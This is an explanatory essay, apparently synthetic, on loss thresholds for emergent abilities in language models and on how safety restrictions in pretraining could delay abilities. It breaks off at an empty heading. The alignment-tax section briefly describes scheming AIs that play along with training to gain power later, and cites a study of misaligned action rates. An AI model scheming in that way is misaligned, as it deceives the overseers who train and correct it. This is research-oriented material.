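# Loss thresholds for emergent abilities, and how a small loss penalty delays them

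## Pretraining loss, abrupt abilities and the cost of restricting training

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting each next piece of text in a very large collection. Researchers track progress with the pretraining loss, a measure of prediction error that falls smoothly as developers use more computation. Many abilities appear more abruptly. On three-digit arithmetic, for instance, models score near zero over a wide range of amounts of computation and then begin to succeed. One explanation is that an ability begins when the pretraining loss drops below a particular value, the loss threshold. If that is right, a safety measure that slightly raises the loss could delay an ability until developers use several times as much computation,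 and tests on small models would not predict the delay.

### Loss, nats and compute

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. The pretraining loss L is the average of this quantity over n tokens of held-out text, that is, text that played no part in training:

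L = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(token i | the tokens before it)

The loss L uses the natural logarithm, so its unit is the nat. The exponential e^(−L) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the right tokens. A loss of 2.0 nats per token means a geometric mean of about 13.5%, and a loss of 1.9 means about 15.0%. A difference of 0.01 nats changes the geometric mean by only one part in a hundred. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the constants in their fits depend on the tokenizer. The loss does too, so comparing two losses makes sense only with the same tokenizer and the same held-out text.

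Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) in a training run. Kaplan and colleagues count about six per parameter per token, two to produce the prediction and four to work out how each parameter should change. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP. For Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

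Chinchilla came out of a study of how loss depends on size and data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The constant E is the irreducible loss, or floor. It stands for the loss of an ideal predictor and should correspond to the entropy of natural text, since even a perfect predictor cannot know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. The term with N is the cost of having finitely many parameters, and the term with D is the cost of training for finitely many steps on a finite sample. A developer with a fixed budget can trade one against the other. Minimising the loss under C = 6ND makes N grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)), and with these values both terms shrink as the same power of compute. What remains is a law in compute alone:

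L(C) = E + K·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

Here K is a constant and γ is the scaling exponent. If γ = 0.15, for example, ten times the compute reduces the loss above the floor by about 29%.

Some published exponents are smaller. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a law without a floor and found an exponent of 0.050, though they noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published fits and finds values near 0.05 in nearly all those that leave out the floor. These exponents differ from γ, which applies only to the loss above the floor. If the loss is 2.4 nats and the floor is 1.6, only a third of the loss can still fall, so a γ of 0.15 looks locally like a pure power law with exponent 0.05.

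OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a law with a floor to runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The law predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code with high accuracy, but a good prediction of one loss does not determine E and γ separately. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the parametric fit of Hoffmann's team and found that the original optimizer had stopped too early and that rounding had biased the published constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show that careful fitting does not remove the difficulty. On synthetic data they found two curves, both within 1% of the best possible fit, whose estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6 at 300 times the range of the training runs. Because the curve is so flat, a tiny error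 in nats can be a very large error in FLOP, and a small rise in loss may take a lot of extra compute to offset.

### Abilities that appear with scale

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, but developers mostly care about particular abilities. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they measure scale by training compute and number of parameters. Performance on a task that requires such an ability stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then climbs well above it. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, report that researchers still use this definition most, although they also survey a dispute over whether the jumps come from the choice of metric.

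One example is arithmetic, tested with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models, OpenAI's series from 2020, scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which corresponds to 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google series, did the same at about 10^23 FLOP and 68 billion parameters. An ability's onset is the amount of training compute at which performance first rises above chance. Each data point is a separate model, so the onset lies between the compute used for the last model that failed and the compute used for the first that succeeded.

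The two series differ by a factor of about five in onset on the same test, so compute alone evidently does not determine when an ability begins. Wei and colleagues do not claim that it does, and they expect that better training data, for example, would make an ability begin earlier. They also plot some abilities against perplexity, which is e^L and so equivalent to the loss. Perplexity and compute were so closely correlated in these models that the plot could not separate their effects. Still, it suggests measuring a model's strength by its loss, with a lower loss meaning a stronger model. An ability then begins at a loss threshold, η, regardless of the mixture of model size and data used to reach it.

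The same paper gives a second example, from the Word in Context benchmark, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it in the one-shot setting (with a single worked example in the prompt), even at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP without that redesign. A chance score alone therefore doesn't show whether a training method cannot produce an ability or only needs more compute.

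### The alignment tax

Safety researchers run into this ambiguity when they want to change pretraining, for example because they worry about scheming. *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines schemers as AIs that play along with their training specifically to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. Because a schemer would behave well in training, good behaviour there is weak evidence against scheming, which gives researchers a reason to make schemers less likely to arise at all. A developer might use a training restriction, such as leaving certain documents out of the training data, limiting the architecture, blocking some of the gradients (the signals that change the parameters) or altering the objective. Any of these may make the model a worse predictor. The loss penalty, δ, is the resulting rise in loss compared with an unrestricted model trained with the same compute.

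In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. A filter that removed most discussion of AI, flagging 9.3% of the pretraining documents, reduced the rate at which the model chose misaligned actions in written scenarios from 45% to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, about 1% of the data, reduced it to 9%. The intervention lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points, which the researchers take as a sign that developers could fit it into their existing pipelines.

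Such a penalty is usually called the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on a general evaluation before safety training minus its score afterwards. This definition suits changes made after pretraining, because a developer can test the same model before and after the change. When the restriction applies to pretraining itself, there is no earlier model to test. Measuring the tax directly would require two full training runs, one with the restriction and one without, and Hoffmann and colleagues observe that it is typically feasible to train a large model only once. Developers therefore try the restriction on small models and extrapolate to larger ones.

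The measured tax can change with model size, though. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested a much milder intervention, a long prompt of fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, placed before each task. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models significantly worse but models of 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better, so testing only the small models would have overestimated the tax. On a test of word prediction, the tax was small at every size. *EvalSafetyGap*, a later survey of how evaluations and safety fail together, offers a reading of such mixed results that seems to me only partly sound.

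*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that safety must reduce usefulness. But measuring them helps only if the test can detect a difference.

The measured tax may underestimate the effect on emergent abilities. By the 6ND rule, each model that Tice and colleagues trained used about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the amount at which GPT-3 models began to do three-digit arithmetic. An ability that emerges well beyond that amount would have added nothing to the measured tax, however the intervention affects it. Forecasts of scores have the same limit. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, but only for problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. The company notes that very low pass rates are difficult or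 impossible to estimate.

### Two onset curves

An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. A multiple-choice test has four options per question, so guessing earns 25%. The unrestricted model's onset is at 10^22 FLOP. The restricted model needs ten times as much compute to reach any given score, so its onset is at 10^23 FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Unrestricted model | Restricted model | Difference (points) |
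|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 10^22 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 10^23 | 55% | 25% | 30 |
| 10^24 | 80% | 55% | 25 |
| 10^25 | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| 10^26 | 94% | 90% | 4 |

A developer who tests the restriction at 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP will measure no drop in performance, because both models score at chance. More test questions or repeated runs would not change this result. At compute levels between the two onsets, only the unrestricted model has the ability. A developer who adopted the restriction because of the small test and then paid for a 10^23 FLOP run would get a model that still scores at chance.

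At 10^26 FLOP, far above both onsets, the gap narrows again to 4 points, mostly because both models are nearing the test's maximum score. The restricted model still needs ten times the compute to reach any given score, so the compute delay factor, k, is still ten. A harder test with a later onset could show a gap of 30 points between the same two models. The gap in points, unlike k in this sketch, therefore depends heavily on which test the developer picks and at what scale.

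The small runs show one sign of the delay. If the restriction works by making the model a worse predictor, the restricted model's loss is already higher at 10^21 FLOP, perhaps by a few hundredths of a nat. This gap is easy to dismiss when the two models have identical test scores. The length of the delay it implies depends on the scaling exponent and on how far the loss threshold is above the irreducible loss.

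Whether a real restriction behaves like the one in the sketch depends on three things. The first is whether there is a loss threshold at all. If performance improves gradually from the start, a sensitive enough test could detect the restriction's effect in small models. The second is how the loss penalty changes with compute. The loss above the floor shrinks as compute grows, so a penalty that stays constant in nats makes up a growing share of it, while one that shrinks in proportion does not. The third is whether the restriction moves the threshold. Two models with the same average loss may have learned different things, so a restricted model might need a lower or higher loss than an unrestricted one before the ability begins.

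## The evidence that abilities begin at a loss threshold

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) supply most of the evidence for a loss threshold in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They started by observing that size and compute don't reliably predict which model is more capable. Meta's LLaMA-13B has 13 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion and took less compute to train, yet it scores higher on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Meta had used more tokens and filtered them better. A model's loss reflects its data as well as its size, so the researchers asked whether models with equal loss also have equal abilities.

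Models with the same pretraining loss might still differ in how well they answer exam questions. A model's probability of giving the correct answer to a question is e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the task loss, the loss on that answer alone. The pretraining loss is an average over the training text, so a model could lower it without getting better at exam questions. If the training text contains nothing like the question, success depends on how well the model generalises, which might vary with size even at equal pretraining loss.

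### Three long runs and 28 short ones

The experiments varied model size and the amount of data and held almost everything else fixed. Every model trained on the same 4:1 mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer (a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens) and the same slightly modified LLaMA architecture. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 3, 3 and 2.5 trillion tokens. Their training compute, by the 6ND rule, was about 2.7 × 10^22, 1.1 × 10^23 and 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The researchers saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model partway through training, roughly every 43 billion tokens, which gave them about 200 to test. They plotted the loss on training text rather than held-out text, but 93.4% of the documents occurred only once in training, so the two losses should be close.

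The twelve tests cover six kinds of task, each in English and in Chinese. When Du and colleagues plotted the scores against loss, the checkpoints of all three models fell on the same curve. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the points of two models are indistinguishable at a loss of around 2.0. When they plotted the same scores against compute, the models formed separate curves on most tasks.

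A checkpoint from the middle of a run is an imperfect substitute for a finished model, because developers usually keep lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, until the end of the run. The researchers therefore trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, using 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. These models largely fell on the same curves. On the four tasks where the threshold shows up, however, all 28 scored close to chance, so their results support only the flat part of the curve. The evidence for the rise comes from the three long runs, one at each size.

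### Eight gradual tasks and four late ones

On eight of the twelve tests, scores improve from the start as the loss falls. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and GSM8K-Chinese), scores stay at chance until the loss reaches about 2.2 nats per token and then climb. On MMLU, where each question has four options, accuracy stays at around 25% until that point.

The table gives two correlations between score and loss for each test. The Spearman coefficient, listed first, measures how consistently the score rises as the loss falls, and the Pearson coefficient measures how close the relation is to a straight line. Both would be −1 for a perfect relation.

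| Kind of task | English test | Spearman, Pearson | Chinese test | Spearman, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA | −0.996, −0.994 | NLPCC-KBQA | −0.984, −0.982 |
| Choosing the likely continuation | HellaSwag | −0.996, −0.994 | ClozeT | −0.986, −0.985 |
| Questions about a passage | RACE | −0.977, −0.963 | C3 | −0.988, −0.993 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | −0.978, −0.988 | CLUEWSC | −0.947, −0.972 |
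| Exam questions | MMLU | −0.804, −0.903 | C-Eval | −0.831, −0.884 |
| Maths word problems | GSM8K | −0.975, −0.874 | GSM8K-Chinese | −0.948, −0.829 |

Correlation coefficients near −1 are weaker evidence than they seem. Loss falls and scores rise in any successful training run, so the two would correlate strongly even if loss had no special role. The stronger evidence is that three models of very different sizes follow the same curve of score against loss, because they used very different amounts of compute to reach the same loss.

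The lower coefficients in the last two rows are roughly what a flat stretch followed by a climb would produce. Along the flat stretch, random variation determines which checkpoint scores higher, which weakens the Spearman coefficient, and the bend weakens the Pearson coefficient. GSM8K fits this description less well than MMLU, because its Spearman coefficient is about the same as that of RACE, which improves from the start. The coefficients come from the same checkpoints, so GSM8K's flat stretch can't simply contain fewer points than MMLU's. Its scores were probably already rising before the loss fell to 2.2, by amounts too small to notice on a plot.

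Du and colleagues describe performance as climbing gradually once the loss falls below the critical value. The slope of the curve changes at the threshold, but a model with a loss slightly below it scores only slightly better than chance. Berti and colleagues overstate this result when they write in their survey that performance improved abruptly, which would mean that a model went from guessing to competence over a tiny change in loss.

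A kink is harder to locate than a jump. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the standard error of a guessing model's accuracy is about 0.4 percentage points. C-Eval, the Chinese exam benchmark, has 1,346 questions in the version used here and a standard error of about 1.2 points. A one-point rise would stand out on MMLU but fall within one standard error on C-Eval. Even if both curves bent at the same loss, C-Eval could appear to have the lower threshold.

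The kink does not seem to come from pass-or-fail scoring. On MMLU and C-Eval, it remains when the researchers replace accuracy with the probability of the correct option and, on their reading, when they use the Brier score, a squared-error measure. The three long runs also show a tipping point on three more tasks, all from the benchmark BIG-bench, that Wei and colleagues had listed as emerging with model size.

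### From a loss threshold to a model size

Wei and colleagues had defined emergent abilities by size. Du and colleagues propose to define them by loss instead: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. Taken literally, this covers nearly every ability, since a model with random parameters has none. The formula that goes with the definition is more specific:

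normalised score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Guessing gives a normalised score of 0, and f(L) increases as L decreases. The score has a kink at η if f(L) approaches zero as L approaches η from below. The formula also allows a jump there, because it does not require f to start from zero.

To translate the loss threshold into a model size, they use a scaling law for models with different numbers of parameters N that all train on the same number of tokens:

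L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here N₀ and α are constants, and L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach with that many tokens. The ability is present when L(N) is below η, that is, when (N₀/N)^α is less than η − L∞. Solving for N gives the size threshold:

N > N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that L∞ is 1.8, N₀ is 100 million, α is 0.3 and η is 2.2. The size threshold is then about 2.1 billion parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.30 and scores at chance, while one with 10 billion has a loss of 2.05 and scores above chance. Someone who plotted scores against size would conclude that the ability requires 2.1 billion parameters, although size matters here only because it lowers the loss.

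Because the number of tokens D is fixed, the constant L∞ equals E + B/D^β in the notation of Hoffmann and colleagues, which is higher than the floor E. With fewer tokens, L∞ and the size threshold both rise. If L∞ rises from 1.8 to 2.0 in the example, the threshold moves from 2.1 to 21 billion parameters, and if it reaches 2.2, no model of any size acquires the ability. This would help explain why two series of models can begin to do the same task at different sizes.

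### One threshold for four tasks

Because loss depends on the text and the tokenizer, the number 2.2 applies only to this corpus and tokenizer. If a new tokenizer needed 10% fewer tokens for the same text and the total loss did not change, 2.2 nats per token would become 2.44. Du and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a possible remedy, which is to measure all models on one public validation set and correct for vocabulary size.

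The shared threshold is more puzzling, because some of the four tasks are in English and some in Chinese, and some require a letter as the answer and others a number. The researchers call this surprising. They attribute the late start to difficulty. MMLU and C-Eval use questions from school, university and professional exams, and the maths problems had seemed out of reach for pretrained models until researchers began prompting the models to write out their reasoning. The format alone cannot be the cause, because RACE has almost the same format as MMLU and improves from the start. But difficulty only explains why the four tasks begin late, not why they share a threshold, since there is no obvious reason why a school maths problem and a professional exam question should be equally difficult.

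The coincidence may be partly explained by similarities between the tasks. GSM8K-Chinese is a translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval is a Chinese counterpart of MMLU. Since the loss on the mixed text predicted English and Chinese scores equally well, one would expect similar thresholds within each pair, which leaves only the agreement between the two pairs as a coincidence.

The thresholds also agree only approximately. The paper gives them as "all around 2.2", which would fit both 2.15 and 2.25. In the invented example above, a model reaches a loss of 2.15 at 3.3 billion parameters and 2.25 at 1.4 billion, so one ability could need a model more than twice as large as the other.

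Another possibility is that the four tests share a prerequisite that the models did not meet until the loss reached 2.2. The experiments do not identify this prerequisite, and it would have to be narrower than the ability to use worked examples in the prompt. All four tests include such examples, but so do TriviaQA, RACE and their Chinese counterparts, and scores on those improve from the start.

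### Tests on other models

Du and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two other model families. For LLaMA, they read the losses and the scores on six tests of question answering and common sense off the figures in Meta's paper. The four sizes follow one trend, except that the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models at equal loss during roughly the first 10% of its training. They suspect that Meta had smoothed the curves, but they could not check. For Pythia, whose checkpoints are public, they measured the loss themselves, and all sizes follow the same curve on each of six tasks.

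These results support the general link between loss and performance, but the researchers say that neither the Pythia nor the LLaMA models can be used to study emergence. The largest Pythia model never beats chance on MMLU or GSM8K. Meta did not release LLaMA's checkpoints, and its curves for those two tests are not available. So the paper's evidence for a threshold depends on one laboratory's corpus.

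The closest thing to an independent replication is by Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They used public checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and four tests: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday matters) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). With a few examples in the prompt, the smallest model stays near chance throughout its training, while the two larger ones begin to do better before the end of theirs. To each set of scores they fitted a line that is flat at first and then bends upwards:

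score = B + A · max(η − L, 0)

Here B is the score before the ability begins, A is the slope of the climb, and η is the loss at the bend (the paper uses a different letter). Abilities also start late in models trained on another corpus. Two of these tests, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, need no specialist knowledge, so exam-level difficulty is probably not the only thing that delays an ability.

The same study tested whether loss is the right variable. Finetuning, which is further training on examples of the task, makes an ability begin at a higher pretraining loss, and more finetuning data moves the bend to a still higher loss. The researchers finetuned checkpoints of the smallest model, which has 3 billion parameters, on different amounts of data and extrapolated back to the handful of examples in a prompt. On all four tests, the predicted bend was within 0.1 nats of the one they later fitted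 using all three model sizes. If size had a strong effect at equal loss, a prediction from the smallest model should have failed for the larger ones.

But this is not a clean test of whether a threshold exists, because fitting a bent line always produces a bend, even if the true curve is smooth and starts out nearly flat. Earlier researchers had fitted performance well with an exponential function of the loss, which has no threshold. Snell and colleagues chose the bent line because they wanted a definite starting point to predict. On GSM8K, that point is again unclear. Three checkpoints of the smallest model lie beyond the fitted bend but score below 3%, and always giving the most common answer in the training set would score 2.6%. The correlations of Du and colleagues suggest a slow early rise on GSM8K, which could likewise come from better guessing.

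OpenLLaMA also shows that the threshold depends on the training text. Its two versions, V1 and V2, differ only in their corpus. Snell and colleagues measured the loss of both on the validation set of C4, a public collection of web text. On MMLU and CommonsenseQA, V2 began to beat chance at a higher C4 loss than V1, which the researchers take as a sign that V2's data is better. Measuring loss on a common validation set, as Du and colleagues suggest, therefore does not give models trained on different corpora the same threshold. A safety measure that removes documents from pretraining also changes the corpus, so a developer cannot assume that the threshold stays the same.

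Architecture and training method could also matter. Du and colleagues did not examine models that send each token through only part of the network, or optimizers other than AdamW, the standard one. Berti and colleagues add that the evidence is correlational, so a common cause could both lower the loss and improve the ability. They also cite work in which models with equal loss had unequal abilities.

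### Repeated data, a toy problem and OLMo

A milder change to the training text left the relation between loss and performance intact. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on samples of the open corpus Dolma-3. They stretched the data by repeating it or by adding paraphrases written by a small language model. They measured validation loss in bits per byte, which avoids the dependence on the tokenizer because a text has the same number of bytes for every model. Average accuracy on five tests followed a single curve against validation loss for all model sizes and both ways of stretching the data.

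Qin and colleagues conclude that validation loss predicts ability regardless of the training setup. Their experiments support this for repetition and paraphrase, which mostly preserve what the text is about, unlike removing a topic altogether. The experiments also could not test the threshold. The five accuracy tests include HellaSwag and RACE, where Du and colleagues had found gradual improvement from the start. On GSM8K and some other tests the models were near chance, so Qin and colleagues measured the loss on the reference answers instead. This loss also falls along a single curve, but it does not show when the models would begin to get answers right.

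Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested the threshold directly in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, though on a toy problem without language. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict sequences of five-number vectors. Each sequence follows its own fixed rule for turning one vector into the next. The training examples switch back and forth between several sequences, and a label marks which one comes next. To predict the first vector after a label that has occurred before, the model has to recall which sequence the label stands for. For the second vector, it can instead identify the sequence from the first vector, which is easier.

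The team trained four sizes of model. The larger ones acquired both abilities after fewer training examples, but the differences between sizes mostly disappeared when the researchers plotted performance against held-out loss. The models began to predict the first vector at a loss of about 0.065 and the second at a little over 0.1. (The loss here is a mean squared error, so these numbers are not in nats.) The exception was the "tiny" model, which in one version of the test began to predict the first vector at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others, a large difference relative to 0.065. Otherwise, the result agrees with Du and colleagues that the threshold does not depend on size. But the two abilities have clearly different thresholds, which makes it even more curious that exam questions and maths problems share one.

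Daniels and colleagues also studied a real language model, OLMo-2 7B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. They gave it two examples of English sentences with Spanish translations and asked for a third. When the prompt labeled the sentences just "X" and "Y", the model began improving sharply at predicting the first token of the translation at around 50,000 training steps. With the labels "English" and "Spanish", it predicted that token much better, and the gap in performance between the first and second tokens disappeared. A checkpoint has the same pretraining loss whichever prompt it receives, so a loss threshold applies to a task together with its prompt, and a better prompt may reveal an ability at a higher loss.

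The translation experiment tracks performance by training steps, while *From Copying to Composition* (2026) uses tokens. It estimates when OLMo-2 7B passes fixed accuracy levels on the parts of a task that the model has to learn from examples in the prompt. Copying comes first, at 11 billion tokens, and the two required features follow at 76 and 338 billion. On the complete task with held-out items, the model passes the level at about 1.5 trillion tokens if it can choose among four options, but only at about 3.6 trillion if it has to write the exact answer. The answer format can thus more than double the number of tokens at which an ability appears to begin.

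*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that OLMo-2 7B had learned to retrieve a label according to an item's class by 630 billion tokens, while the 1B model still had not after 4 trillion. This would be expected if the ability began at a certain loss, because a larger model reaches a given loss after fewer tokens. A compute threshold would fit almost as well, since both amounts of training come to between 2 and 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The study also tested six checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, and all performed at chance.

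There appears to be no published test of the loss threshold on OLMo. The checkpoints are public, so testing it would require no new pretraining. Researchers would have to measure each checkpoint's loss on the same held-out text, for at least two model sizes, and plot it against scores on a test such as MMLU, on which early checkpoints do no better than guessing. They would also have to check whether a curve with a kink fits the results better than a smooth one.

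## Why a smoothly falling loss could produce an abrupt ability

Pretraining loss falls smoothly, yet the model exam scores that Du and colleagues measured start to rise abruptly at a certain loss. Pass-or-fail scoring does not seem to cause this, so the cause may lie inside the model or in the training data. In a restricted model, the loss penalty determines the delay if whatever triggers the ability always occurs at a certain average loss. But if the trigger hardly affects average loss, the restriction could delay the ability while barely raising the loss.

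### Skills learned in order of frequency

A smoothly falling average loss can hide many sudden changes. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a language model learns separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first.

Suppose that a skill matters for 1 token in 10,000, and that learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 3 nats. The probability of the right token rises by a factor of about 20, for instance from 4% to 80%. The average loss falls by 3 × 1/10,000, or 0.0003 nats. A test of that skill would show a sudden improvement, but the drop in average loss would be too small to notice on a plot.

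Many such steps can add up to a scaling law. Rank the skills by how often text requires them, and let the skill of rank r matter for a share of tokens proportional to r^(−(1+s)), where s is a positive constant. If every skill saves the same amount on the tokens that need it, the loss above the floor is the sum of what the missing skills would save. For a model with the first n skills, this gives

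L(n) ≈ E + c · n^(−s)

where c is another constant. Larger models have room for more skills, and longer training gives time for rarer ones, so the loss falls as a power of either.

The fixed order also gives each skill a loss threshold. A model with loss L(n) has the first n skills and no others, so a model gains the skill of rank r when its loss falls to L(r), whether through larger size or more data. Du and colleagues found that the threshold did not depend on model size. But skills of different frequency should appear at different losses, so exam questions and maths problems would need a common prerequisite to share a threshold.

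Michaud and colleagues built an artificial data set with this structure. It has 500 subtasks, whose frequencies follow a power law. In each, the task is to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 is odd or even. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured the smoothing on a similar problem with 64 subtasks. The fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the typical fall on a single subtask.

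The idea that models learn discrete skills fits real text less well. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest this is because most tokens draw on many skills. They concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. To look for separate skills, they grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients in the smallest model. Some of the clusters look like skills, such as continuing a numerical sequence. The cluster sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 implied by the scaling exponent. Since the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, this agreement is weak evidence.

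For a restricted model, the prediction depends on whether the order of the skills stays the same. If a restriction makes all learning less efficient, the model learns every skill later but at the same loss as before. A data filter that removes half of the text requiring one skill could instead change the order by delaying that skill. Michaud and colleagues suggest that, in a single pass over the data, the number of steps needed to learn a skill may be inversely proportional to its frequency, so the filtered skill would take twice as many steps. Until the restricted model in the example above learned it, the model's average loss would be only 0.0003 nats too high. At a loss of 2.4 nats, with a floor of 1.6 and a γ of 0.15, about 0.25% more compute makes up that difference, so one could not tell from the average loss that the filtered skill needs 100% more.

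The doubling is only a rough guide. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps, so rare skills may arrive sooner than their frequency implies. Minniti and colleagues revise the rule so that the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, where difficulty depends on the skills the model already has. For example, a network that can square a number may learn to compute x^8 by squaring three times, which could be much easier than learning it directly. Filtering out the text that teaches a prerequisite could therefore delay a skill even if all of that skill's own examples remain.

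Minniti and colleagues also changed the order of learning by changing only the data. Networks learned a prerequisite task before the task that depended on it when examples of the two were about equally common. When examples of the dependent task were five times as common, the networks mostly learned it first, apparently by a direct shortcut. The researchers have not tested the theory on natural language, but they cite *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of pretraining, as evidence that language models learn component tasks before composite ones.

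### Abilities that need several skills at once

A model can seem to gain an ability suddenly when a task combines several skills, even if each skill improves steadily. Suppose the task takes five independent skills. If the model applies each correctly 50% of the time, it completes the task 3% of the time. At 80% per skill it succeeds 33% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 77%. The success rate rises late and steeply, but the rise has no exact starting point, so an apparent kink would only mark where it becomes larger than the noise.

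Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, saw a late rise of this kind in small diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The training images showed large red circles and figures that differed from them in only one property: shape, colour or size. When tested on combinations missing from the training data, the models learned to produce large blue triangles, which differ in two properties, before small blue triangles, which differ in all three. The ability to combine properties appeared suddenly. The scoring contributes to this suddenness because the researchers define accuracy as the product of three probabilities, one per property, but the same arithmetic applies to any task in which one wrong step makes the answer wrong.

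*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) derives a true threshold from a different model of composition, which treats skills as points in a random network. Small clusters in such a network merge into one giant cluster once the average number of links per point exceeds one. The ability to do a task that combines many skills therefore begins at a definite point. A test that mixes tasks with different requirements averages over several such thresholds, so its score rises more smoothly.

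Partial progress seems to be visible before the task succeeds in some cases but not in others. In one of the two-part tasks that Minniti and colleagues built, the loss fell to a plateau when the network had learned the first part and fell again when it learned the second. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually build useful internal features while their performance stays poor, and then suddenly master the task.

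Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, relate a model's ability to combine skills to its average loss. They take the scaling law as given instead of modeling training. They assume that understanding any passage of text requires a few skills drawn at random, and that a model's errors on questions about the passages closely track its excess loss, the loss above the floor. They define competence at a skill as the model's success rate on passages that require it, and competence at a combination of skills as its success rate on passages that require all of them.

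Under these assumptions, dividing the excess loss by m gives a model the same guaranteed competence at combinations of m skills as it had at single skills. Pairs of skills need half the excess loss, and groups of four need a quarter. In the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, the excess loss roughly halves when both parameters and data grow tenfold, which by the 6ND rule takes 100 times the compute. The guarantee only sets a minimum competence, so real models may manage the combinations sooner. Arora and Goyal expect gradual improvement on most tasks and prefer the term "slow emergence".

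The proof allows the errors to fall on any passages, so it would also cover a restricted model with the same excess loss. But it applies to most skills, not to any particular one. It might show, for example, that at least 80% of skills have an error rate of at most 16%, but the ability a developer cares about could be among the other 20%. The theory also cannot predict how quickly the loss falls on different kinds of text, such as everyday prose and mathematics. If a restriction raised the loss on mathematics and lowered it slightly on everything else, the average could stay the same while combinations of mathematical skills emerged later.

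Under the product rule, small drops in several skills combine into a larger drop on the task that needs them all. If a restriction lowers each of five skills from 90% to 85%, success on the combined task falls from 59% to 44%. If it blocks one of the five completely, the model fails the combined task however good the other four are.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

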